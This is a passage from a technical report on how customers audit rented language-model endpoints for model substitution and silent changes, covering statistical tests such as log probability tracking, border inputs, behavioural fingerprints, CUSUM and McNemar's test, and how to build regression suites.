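Suppose that, on one prompt, the named model chooses "7" 60% of the time, a possible substitute 20%, and the reseller's endpoint 50%. The reseller could be sending 25% of requests to that substitute, or 50% to another model that chooses "7" 40% of the time. The checker needs several prompts to tell these explanations apart.

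In simulations where the reseller used the substitute for every request, the method identified the right substitute 99.9% of the time with ten answers per prompt. With an even mixture of two models, the typical error in the estimated share was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200. The simulations used stored answers from the 16 models, and the true substitute was always on the list of candidates. On a real service, the estimate would be misleading if the substitute were missing from the list or if the reseller treated the test prompts differently from ordinary requests.

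### When the same model fails

Miao and colleagues also measured how often their test rejects an endpoint that is serving the right model with different settings. They varied the system prompt, temperature, output limit or other settings of the same four models in up to 26 ways and ran 100 audits of each combination.

Models sometimes failed the test after small changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, or slightly changing the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after any of these changes, but the other three models often failed after some of them. DeepSeek Flash almost never passed when told to answer directly, use lowercase or reply in a set format. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, such as a new persona or a long passage of unrelated text.

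As with the model equality test, a rejection therefore doesn't prove that the seller swapped the model.

Answers to some questions are less sensitive to settings. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure facts with numerical answers, at the edge of a model's knowledge. It keeps only the questions that the developer's endpoint answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. Another model is unlikely to repeat the same wrong answers. A new system prompt also affects a model's recall of facts less than it affects the model's choice of a random number.

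The checker asks the developer's endpoint the questions again, measures how often its answers change, and sets a cautious upper limit $p_0$ on that rate. If $k$ of the reseller's $n$ answers differ from the developer's, the p-value is the probability of at least $k$ differences if each answer had a chance $p_0$ of differing. With a limit of 15%, a reseller whose answers differed on 30 of 100 questions would have a p-value of about 0.0001.

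In a test with five models and six sets of deployment settings, this method caught all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials with the right model. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. Fang and colleagues then audited 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms and found seven that were inconsistent with the developer's own endpoints. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, more than with Miao's method.

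Even a fairly accurate test can produce many false accusations when most sellers are honest. Suppose 10 of 100 resellers substitute models, and a checker tests all 100 with Bruckner's full set of questions, with an error rate of 7.3% in each direction. The test would catch about nine of the ten dishonest sellers but also flag about seven of the 90 honest ones. Roughly two in five flagged sellers would be honest, and the share would be higher if honest sellers used different settings from the reference.

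Researchers who publish these audits tend to word their findings carefully. Bruckner presents the anomalies he found "not as accusations of fraud" and lists updated weights and permitted quantisation among the innocent explanations. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint sold under one name matches another model, but add that such a match doesn't establish the seller's intent.

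If a reseller fails one of these tests, the buyer can fairly say that its answers differed from the developer's on a given date with the same requested settings. That may be enough for a complaint even if the model is genuine, because adding a hidden prompt or ignoring the requested temperature would also break a promise of unmodified access.

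## Watching an endpoint for change over time

A buyer who has no trusted reference can still compare an endpoint with its own earlier behaviour. If its answers to the same set of prompts differ between March and June, something has changed. This method, *change detection*, can't show whether the original model was genuine or what has replaced it.

Most monitors follow the same routine:

1. Record a baseline by sending fixed prompts, with fixed settings, over several days.
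2. Send the same prompts again on a schedule, such as once an hour.
3. Compute a score for how far the new answers are from the baseline.
4. Raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold chosen in advance. If the change is real, record a new baseline.

The baseline should cover both busy and quiet hours, because a server's load can affect its answers. It should also stay fixed until there is an alarm. Suppose a host moves another 5% of its requests to a new model each day. The endpoint will never look very different from the day before, but after 20 days the new model will be answering all of them.

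*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats monitoring as *statistical process control*, the kind of statistics factories use to detect when a machine has gone out of adjustment. A lower alarm threshold catches changes sooner but raises more false alarms.

### Adding up small shifts with CUSUM

A small change may never produce one dramatic score, but it will push many scores slightly in the same direction. E. S. Page proposed a way to accumulate such shifts in 1954, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM. After each check, the monitor updates a running total:

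$$G_t=\max\left(0,\;G_{t-1}+X_t-\mu_0-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

Here $X_t$ is the new score, $\mu_0$ is the average score during the baseline, and $\delta$ is the size of the shift the checker wants to detect. The total starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold $h$. While nothing has changed, subtracting $\delta/2$ at each check keeps bringing the total back to zero. After a shift of size $\delta$, the total grows by $\delta/2$ per check on average.

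Suppose the score averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the checker wants to catch a shift of 2, and $h$ is 10. If the next seven scores are 9, 13, 12, 11, 14, 12 and 15, the total goes 0, 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 11, and the alarm sounds on the seventh check, even though no score was more than 2.5 standard deviations above average.

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) describes a monitor for AI models in mobile networks that uses this rule, along with a formula for choosing the threshold. The average number of checks before an alarm is roughly

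$$\frac{e^{-2\vartheta b}+2\vartheta b-1}{2\vartheta^2},\qquad b=\frac{h}{\sigma}+1.166$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score and $\vartheta$ is the average step of the sum per check, in standard deviations. In the example, $\vartheta$ is −0.5 before the change and 0.5 after it:

| Threshold | Checks between false alarms | Checks needed to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (5 standard deviations) | About 940 | About 10 |
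| 16 (8 standard deviations) | About 19,100 | About 16 |

With hourly checks, raising the threshold from 10 to 16 would reduce false alarms from one every 39 days to about one every two years, but would delay detection by about six hours. A rule that tests each score separately, with one false alarm every 940 checks, would need about 52 checks on average to detect the same shift.

These figures assume that the scores follow a bell curve, are independent of one another and have a known average. Xie warns that successive scores from a deployed language model are often dependent. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that the average is usually either a target or an estimate from preliminary data. A rented model has no target, so its average has to be estimated. If the estimate is too low by more than $\delta/2$, the total will climb until the alarm sounds, even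 though the endpoint is unchanged.

### Log probability tracking

The score must also be cheap to collect, since the monitor may collect it thousands of times a year. Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap one for endpoints that return log probabilities. Their method, *log probability tracking*, sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply. It discards the token and keeps the list of likely tokens with their log probabilities.

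To compare two periods, the checker collects $N$ replies from each and averages every token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the checker gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. The score is the average gap between the two periods:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens seen and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$. If three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 last week and −0.62, −1.05 and −3.03 this week, the gaps are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so $S$ is 0.10. Shuffling the replies between the two periods then gives a p-value.

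A one-letter prompt is enough to detect change because most changes to a model, such as further training, alter weights throughout it and so slightly affect almost every answer. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, raised the AUC by only about 0.01 compared with the prompt "x".

#### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a set of 290 slightly altered models. They took five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each by fine-tuning them on between 1 and 512 conversations, deleting some of the weights, or adding random noise to all of them. They also mixed the test prompts with other traffic so that changes in batching would disturb the log probabilities, as happens on a real server.

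They compared log probability tracking with the model equality test and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions:

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality test | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one sample per prompt each hour. The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the overall difference in accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. Tracking was also clearly better at finding the smallest changes. It reliably detected when the researchers had deleted about 0.1% of a model's weights, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and 50% for the model equality test.

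All three methods performed poorly on *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. One LoRA step changed a small Qwen model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning did.

TinyChange doesn't include quantised copies or new system prompts, although customers have good reason to worry about both. The AUC of 0.915 therefore measures how well the method detects altered weights in fairly small models, and the method could do better or worse on other changes.

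### How often live endpoints change

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million replies. They compared each set of 24 replies with the 24 before it. To report a change, they required $S$ to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

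| Provider | Changes | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
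| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 changes were on free versions of endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so there were slightly fewer separate events.

The true rate of change was probably higher, because the live rule was much less sensitive than the TinyChange test. For $S$ to exceed 1.0, the typical token's probability has to change by a factor of about 2.7. Comparing each day with the previous one would also miss a gradual switch. The absence of detected changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints is therefore good evidence against large, sudden changes, but weak evidence against small ones. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM.

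Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. Chauvin and colleagues point out that users might expect those models to be the most stable. Most of the monitored endpoints served such models, which explains part of the imbalance, but those endpoints also changed more often. xAI, OpenAI and Azure together had about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 at the other seven providers. The size of that gap is uncertain because the first group had only three changes.

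In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers about changes they had detected earlier. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers had no independent record of what had happened on the servers, so they couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate for the live study.

Providers announce some changes of this kind. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months, about one every two months. A monitor on such an alias can be expected to raise alarms regularly, and whoever runs the monitor should check whether each alarm matches an announcement.

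### Does server noise defeat log probabilities?

Cai and colleagues are much more pessimistic about log probabilities. They compared the same models on two kinds of GPU and with two serving programs, and the log probabilities differed even in the first few tokens. They initially called log probabilities the strongest software evidence available, though not accurate enough. In a later version of their paper, they concluded that nondeterminism on production servers defeats such methods.

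Averaging repeated readings removes some of the noise. GPT-4.1's log probabilities for "x" fluctuated throughout two weeks in August 2025, but each token's values stayed around their own average. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 24 independent readings has a standard deviation of about 0.01.

Averaging more readings can't remove a constant difference between two kinds of chip. This matters to Cai and colleagues, who want to know whether an endpoint matches a copy on the checker's own hardware. It matters much less when the checker compares an endpoint's new readings with its baseline, because both contain the same difference and it cancels out.

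Their verdict is therefore too broad for change detection, but noise still limits what a customer can conclude from an alarm. If a provider moves an unchanged model to a different kind of chip, the hardware difference no longer cancels out, and the alarm will sound. Chauvin and colleagues accept this because any systematic change in the outputs can make research harder to reproduce, but a customer who cares only about a change of model would consider it a false alarm.

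Averages can also hide a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's first routing bug of 2025 was affecting only 0.8% of requests, a monitor sending one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and that one reading would barely have changed a 24-hour average.

### Border inputs: watching a near-tie

Most endpoints return only text. In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues introduced Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) for such endpoints. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token.

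Suppose two tokens have equal logits, so the model chooses each half the time. A small change to the model then raises the first token's logit by 0.01. At temperature 1, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a checker would need a huge number of samples to notice. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.9%, so the model almost always chooses the first token.

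#### The theorem

Chauvin and colleagues describe how detectable a small change is with a *signal-to-noise ratio*:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,h^{\top}J^{\top}\,\Sigma(p)\,J\,h$$

Here, $h$ is the direction in which the weights change, $J$ describes how the logits respond, $T$ is the temperature, and $\Sigma(p)$ measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. For a given number of samples, a higher ratio means the best possible test is less likely to miss the change.

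When only two tokens matter, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first token and $d$ is how strongly the change moves the gap between the two logits. Lowering the temperature has two opposite effects. Dividing by $T^2$ amplifies the signal, but unless the tokens are tied, $p$ approaches 0 or 1 and $p(1-p)$ shrinks towards zero. This table gives the squared ratio when $d$ is 1:

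| | $T=1$ | $T=0.1$ | $T=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | 0.25 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Logits 0.5 apart | 0.24 | 0.66 | About $2\times10^{-18}$ |

By the theorem, as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio goes to zero if there is a single top token and to infinity if at least two are tied. The result for tied tokens holds for almost every direction of change, so the checker doesn't have to guess how the provider might change the model.

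In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, because logits can take any value. In practice, rounding and changing batches allow two tokens with very close logits to both appear at temperature zero. If a provider removed this noise with deterministic software, the checker would probably have to look for border inputs at a temperature slightly above zero.

#### Finding and watching them

In the first stage, the checker sends random one-token prompts, three times each, at temperature zero. Any prompt that gets different answers is a border input. The checker continues until it has found five border inputs, then samples each one 50 times to record how often each answer appears.

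Sampling each candidate prompt three times is a compromise. With only two samples, a border input, whose top two outputs are equally likely, would give the same output twice half the time, so the checker would discard half the border inputs. A fourth sample would waste requests on ordinary prompts unless more than three-quarters of the candidates were border inputs.

In the second stage, the checker regularly sends each of the five prompts three more times and compares the answers with the record.

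With so few samples, false alarms need care. If two tokens are evenly tied, three fresh samples will all agree with probability

$$2\times\left(\frac12\right)^3=\frac14$$

even though nothing has changed. The simplest rule in the paper declares a change if any token appears in one set of samples but not the other. With one prompt, this rule would give a false alarm in a quarter of the checks. With five prompts, at least one would give a false alarm in $1-(3/4)^5$, or about 76%, of the checks.

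All five prompts do this at once much less often, with a probability of $(1/4)^5$, or 1 in 1,024. That is about once every three years with daily checks, or once every six weeks with hourly checks. The real probability could be higher, because requests sent close together may meet the same server conditions and agree more often than independent samples would.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore combined the prompts, using the average *total variation distance*:

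$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_z\left|P(z)-Q(z)\right|$$

where $P(z)$ and $Q(z)$ are the shares of answer $z$ in the old and new samples. For an even tie, three matching answers give a distance of 0.5, while a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. This also handles uneven ties sensibly. If one token used to appear 90% of the time, three samples will all agree in 73% of checks, but a run of the common token adds only 0.1 to the score.

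#### Results

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The model equality test, run at temperature zero, reached 0.88 but cost $67. At a cost similar to B3IT's, its AUC was only 0.61. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

For the live test, the researchers searched 93 endpoints, found border inputs on 53, and checked those 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Four consecutive days of complete agreement on all five prompts would be extremely unlikely by chance. But the rule may have missed some real changes, because a model that settles on one of two evenly tied tokens gives a distance of only about 0.5.

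Eight endpoints changed, including the one that Together AI had redirected. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. With only eight events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to almost five. The two studies also covered different endpoints and used different rules, so the figures don't show that changes became more common between 2025 and 2026.

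Border inputs are specific to an endpoint. Compared with an ordinary prompt, a border input for a model at one host has 2.4 times the odds of being a border input for the same model at another host. For a different model, its odds are almost the same as an ordinary prompt's. The researchers found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic but none in 14,980 requests to the same model at Amazon. After a real change, the old border inputs may stop working, so the checker may have to search again, which costs little. In the live test, the first stage cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

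### Behavioural fingerprints

In March 2026, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, described a monitor that uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so there is nothing to search for at the start or after a change. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests to make one fingerprint. It converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compares the new embeddings with the baseline using the *energy distance*:

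$$D=2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are embeddings of old answers to a prompt, $Y$ and $Y'$ are embeddings of new ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all such pairs. The logic is the same as in the model equality test. The system adds up the distances across all prompts and gets a p-value by shuffling the answers.

To limit the false alarms that come with repeated testing, Leshin and colleagues use *e-values*, which work like winnings from a fair bet against the claim that nothing has changed. One standard conversion is

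$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}$$

A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, while a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. The monitor can multiply the e-values as they arrive. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Four p-values of 0.05 in a row give a product of 25, so moderate evidence can build up to an alarm, much as it does with CUSUM.

That guarantee requires each p-value to be valid whatever the earlier ones were. Stability Monitor compares every fingerprint with the same baseline, so the p-values aren't independent. An unusual baseline could make many later fingerprints look suspicious.

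Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves, making a fingerprint every hour. It detected four kinds of change at the next fingerprint: a switch from Qwen to Llama, an upgrade from one Qwen version to another, new serving software, and a move from 16-bit to 8-bit precision. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The system raised one alarm for each change and none before it, but these trials were too limited to establish a false-alarm rate.

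During live monitoring of Kimi K2 in November 2025, the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, never triggered an alarm, while nearly every fingerprint from the host DeepInfra did. Requests to DeepInfra may have been reaching servers with different setups, since the host is unlikely to have installed a new model every few hours. The authors acknowledge that such variation makes it harder to tell a changed endpoint from one that is always somewhat unstable.

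The system also flagged a change at another host, Parasail, in December 2025. The model had not changed, but Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. This is a rare case of a provider confirming the cause of an alarm.

Fingerprints can also compare hosts with one another. Stability Monitor measures how far each host's answers are from the combined answers of all the others serving the same model, then divides by the typical host's distance. A host that scores 2 is twice as far from the others as the typical host. This method needs no trusted copy of the model, but if most hosts quantise the model, a host serving it at full precision could look like the outlier. Project VAIL's *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting* presents a public website of the results and describes it as an early map of the market, "not a report card".

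### What services allow a monitor to see

| | Log probability tracking | Border inputs | Behavioural fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per check | 1 | 15 | 800 |
| Output per request | 1 token | 1 token | A few tokens |
| What the service must allow | Log probabilities | Very low temperature and a visible first token | Text answers |
| Search needed for each endpoint | No | Yes | No |

The cheapest method relies on log probabilities and works on the fewest endpoints, only 23% of those reachable through OpenRouter. Providers also differ in how many log probabilities they return. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google document up to 20 per token on some interfaces, and Alibaba up to 5 for its Qwen models. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that Anthropic's API returned none.

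Providers can also block requests for very short outputs. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own API. At the prices used for the TinyChange comparison, this minimum would raise the cost of hourly log probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year, which is still cheap.

Border inputs work on more services. In a separate search of 131 inexpensive endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 73% with 1,000 prompts and on 76% with 2,000. When a model reasoned before answering, the researchers turned this off if they could. On a few other endpoints, they had to pay for some reasoning and use its first word. Including these endpoints raised the share to 78%. Two OpenAI models hosted by Amazon had completely hidden reasoning, so the researchers could not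 see the first token.

A fixed temperature also makes changes harder to detect. Where a service accepts only a temperature of 1, as Amazon does for one Claude model, a tie gives a squared signal-to-noise ratio 10,000 times smaller than at 0.01. If a model always reasons, its reasoning is hidden and its temperature is fixed, the checker has little to examine except the final text and needs many more samples.

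No method in the table would reliably catch a change that affects only certain subjects or the later part of an answer. Chauvin and colleagues argue that the vast majority of realistic changes should be visible in the first token, which is plausible for changes to the weights but less so for changes to filters. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, there was no obvious reason for the answer to the prompt "x" to change. A customer who depends on the model's answers to biology questions would have to include some of those questions in the monitor.

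Contracts can restrict testing that is technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of nine developers that sell API access and judged that six could limit outside benchmarking. Cohere's terms prohibit it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses against using their services to build competing products, which could plausibly cover some tests. Among the hosts, Together AI bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking". A provider is unlikely to act against a customer who sends a one-letter prompt every hour to check a service they pay for, but someone who publishes a ranking of providers takes more of a risk. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal exemption for people who test in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

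## Measuring whether the change matters

A change detector can show that an endpoint's answers have changed, but customers usually want to know whether the answers have got worse. The best-known attempt to measure this is a 2023 study of ChatGPT. Critics found mistakes in its first version that anyone testing a model could easily make.

### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the study measured the effect of a known update.

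In the first version of the study, researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called "a complete reversal".

However, all 500 numbers were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with 500 numbers that weren't prime and had no small factors. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". Neither version could do the task, and the update had mostly changed which answer GPT-4 guessed.

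Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers, and on the enlarged set GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one. The 84% is still weak evidence that the March version could recognise primes, because a program that checked only the last digit would score about the same. The researchers drew the new numbers at random from the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5.

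GPT-4's results on other tasks moved in both directions:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Code that ran exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code that worked after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Correct answers to medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers to research questions, using a search tool | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
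| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| Sensitive questions answered after a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |

The two rows on code come from the same 50 programming problems. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running, but the programs themselves were correct more often than the March version's. The first version of the study reported only the fall from 52% to 10%. Formatting also affected the search test, but there it hurt the March version, which sometimes found the right answer and wrote it in a form that the search software couldn't read.

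Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mostly from its initial training, from its behaviour, which developers often adjust afterwards. They argue that the study showed a change in behaviour and no loss of capability. That seems right for the code, but a customer whose software ran GPT-4's programs unedited would still have seen most of them fail. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can affect users in much the same way as a loss of capability.

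One of the best features of Chen and colleagues' study was a check on ordinary variation. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to the opinion survey between March and June. It changed only 2.8% and 7.0% in two comparisons where the same version was run twice, so chance can't explain most of the 27%.

A good test therefore needs questions whose correct answers differ, so that a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. It should score content and format separately. Someone should also read some of the answers, since anyone who had looked at the June programs would have seen the formatting marks.

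### Why a larger distance may not mean worse answers

The tests in earlier sections measure the distance between two sets of answers, but a larger distance may not mean a greater loss of quality. Gao and colleagues checked this using HumanEval, a set of programming problems that software can grade. For many pairs of models and endpoints, they compared the distance from their model equality test with the difference in accuracy.

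The relationship was moderate, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy differences ($R^2 \approx 0.39$). The best-fit line predicted a difference of 6 percentage points even at a distance of zero.

Some pairs produced very different outputs but had almost the same accuracy, often because both got fewer than 10% of the problems right. For example, Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B wrote faulty programs, while a 4-bit copy wrote nonsense such as "simulation!!!!". Both failed, but a programmer might have been able to repair Perplexity's programs.

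Writing style can also change much more than accuracy. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to the same 1,000 questions every day in March and April 2023. By then, several programs trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing from its January answers had become much less accurate. Yet according to Chen and colleagues, most of the changes *ChatLog* found in ChatGPT's scores on common benchmarks were below 5%.

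### Building a regression suite

Programmers use the word *regression* for a fault in something that used to work. A *regression suite* is a fixed set of tests that they rerun after each change. Someone who rents a model can build one in five steps:

1. Collect tasks from their own work, with a clear rule for what counts as a good answer.
2. Fix everything they control, including the model name, system prompt, reasoning effort, output limit and tools. If the tasks involve web pages, use saved copies.
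3. Run the suite twice at the start to see how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.
4. Ask the same questions on a schedule and whenever a change detector raises an alarm.
5. Grade old and new answers in the same way and compare them question by question.

A model's score may depend on the time of day it is tested. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one physics problem to a fixed GPT-4o snapshot ten times every three hours for almost three months in 2025. The average score showed no long-term trend. But about 20% of the variation followed regular cycles, which could together move the score by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

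Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that busy servers could be the cause, but their evidence is indirect. They found no exact 24-hour cycle, only cycles of about 21 and 31 hours, which they explain as a daily rhythm that varies over the week. They also used only one problem. Chauvin and colleagues monitored the same snapshot over a period that included those months and detected no change, although their rule would have missed small changes. In the Hacker News discussion *Arena AI Model ELO History*, an OpenAI employee denied that the company switches to heavily quantised models when demand is high. Running the suite at the same hours each time is still a sensible precaution because it takes no extra effort.

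#### Keeping the grader fixed

Software can grade a program by running it, or a calculation by checking the number. A person or another AI model usually has to grade summaries and advice. If the customer reaches the grading model through an alias, the provider can update that model, and the scores may change even though the tested endpoint has not.

Suppose an endpoint scored 80% on a test suite in March and 76% in June. If June's grader also gives March's answers 76%, the grader has become stricter and there is no evidence that the endpoint got worse. The customer should keep every answer and have the same version of the grader score the old and new ones together. A grading model that the customer downloads and runs can't change without their knowledge.

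The grader doesn't have to be perfect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a grader's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after a change, except when the grader can't recognise the change at all. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the tested model, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

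### How many questions are enough

Suppose a customer wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 78%. If each run uses different questions, the number needed per run for 80% power at a 5% threshold is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the power. The answer is about 6,500 questions per run, far more than most customers have. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that chance can often explain a 2-point gap even on a benchmark with a few thousand questions.

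Asking the same questions each time reduces the number because some questions are hard in both runs and others are easy in both. Only questions whose result flips, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, provide evidence of a change. If a share $f$ of the questions flip and accuracy falls by $d$, the number needed is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(f-d^2)}{d^2}$$

| Fall in accuracy | Different questions | Same questions, 20% flip | Same questions, 10% flip |
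|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 78% | 6,500 | 3,900 | 2,000 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,100 | 620 | 310 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 150 | 70 |

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives about 10% as a typical flip rate between a model and a version optimised to run more cheaply. At that rate, comparing the two models question by question cuts the number of questions needed by more than two-thirds.

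#### Counting the flips

The customer also has to compare the two runs question by question. Suppose accuracy on the same 2,000 questions falls from 80% to 78%. In the second run, the model misses 120 questions it had answered correctly and correctly answers 80 it had missed. A test that compares only the two totals gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is too high to declare a change.

*McNemar's test*, from 1947, uses only the 200 flips. If accuracy hasn't changed, a flip is equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 120 to 80 is about 0.006. This split is therefore good evidence that accuracy has really fallen.

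Kübler and colleagues use a version of the test that detects only drops. It detected an average drop of 0.79 percentage points across several benchmarks in a Llama model with partly quantised calculations (p ≈ 0.00002). With enough questions, they could detect drops as small as 0.3 points.

They also recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, which let them cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the flips. This saves money, but accuracy on the remaining questions no longer represents accuracy on the original set. Questions that rarely flip when a model is quantised could still flip after a different kind of change, such as a stricter safety filter.

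#### When there are only a few hundred tasks

A customer with only 300 tasks can run each one several times and average the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that a model's inconsistency on the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. In controlled experiments, averaging out this inconsistency made it possible to detect differences several times smaller. The customer's result still applies only to those 300 tasks.

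A model that fails one wording of a question will often fail the others, so six wordings don't count as six independent questions. Kaplan uses six wordings of most questions and treats each group of six as one unit in the statistics.

#### Deciding how large a fall matters

A customer should decide before the test how large a fall in score would be acceptable, then check whether the results rule out a larger one. With 2,000 paired questions and a 10% flip rate, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. If the two runs score the same and the customer can accept a fall of 2 points, the endpoint passes. With 200 questions, the margin would be about 4.4 points, so equal scores would not rule out an unacceptable fall.

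### Testing refusals and harmful answers

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its safety gets worse. A regression suite therefore needs both harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless requests that look similar, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, just as a model that always guessed "prime" would have in the first ChatGPT test.

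Changes in safety can affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. In an early experiment, Kaplan combined seven kinds of behaviour into one score, which stayed the same even though two of the seven had clearly changed. Reporting each kind separately solves this problem but increases false alarms. If a customer tests ten independent kinds of behaviour at a threshold of 0.05, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Dividing the threshold by ten keeps that chance below 5% but makes real changes harder to detect.

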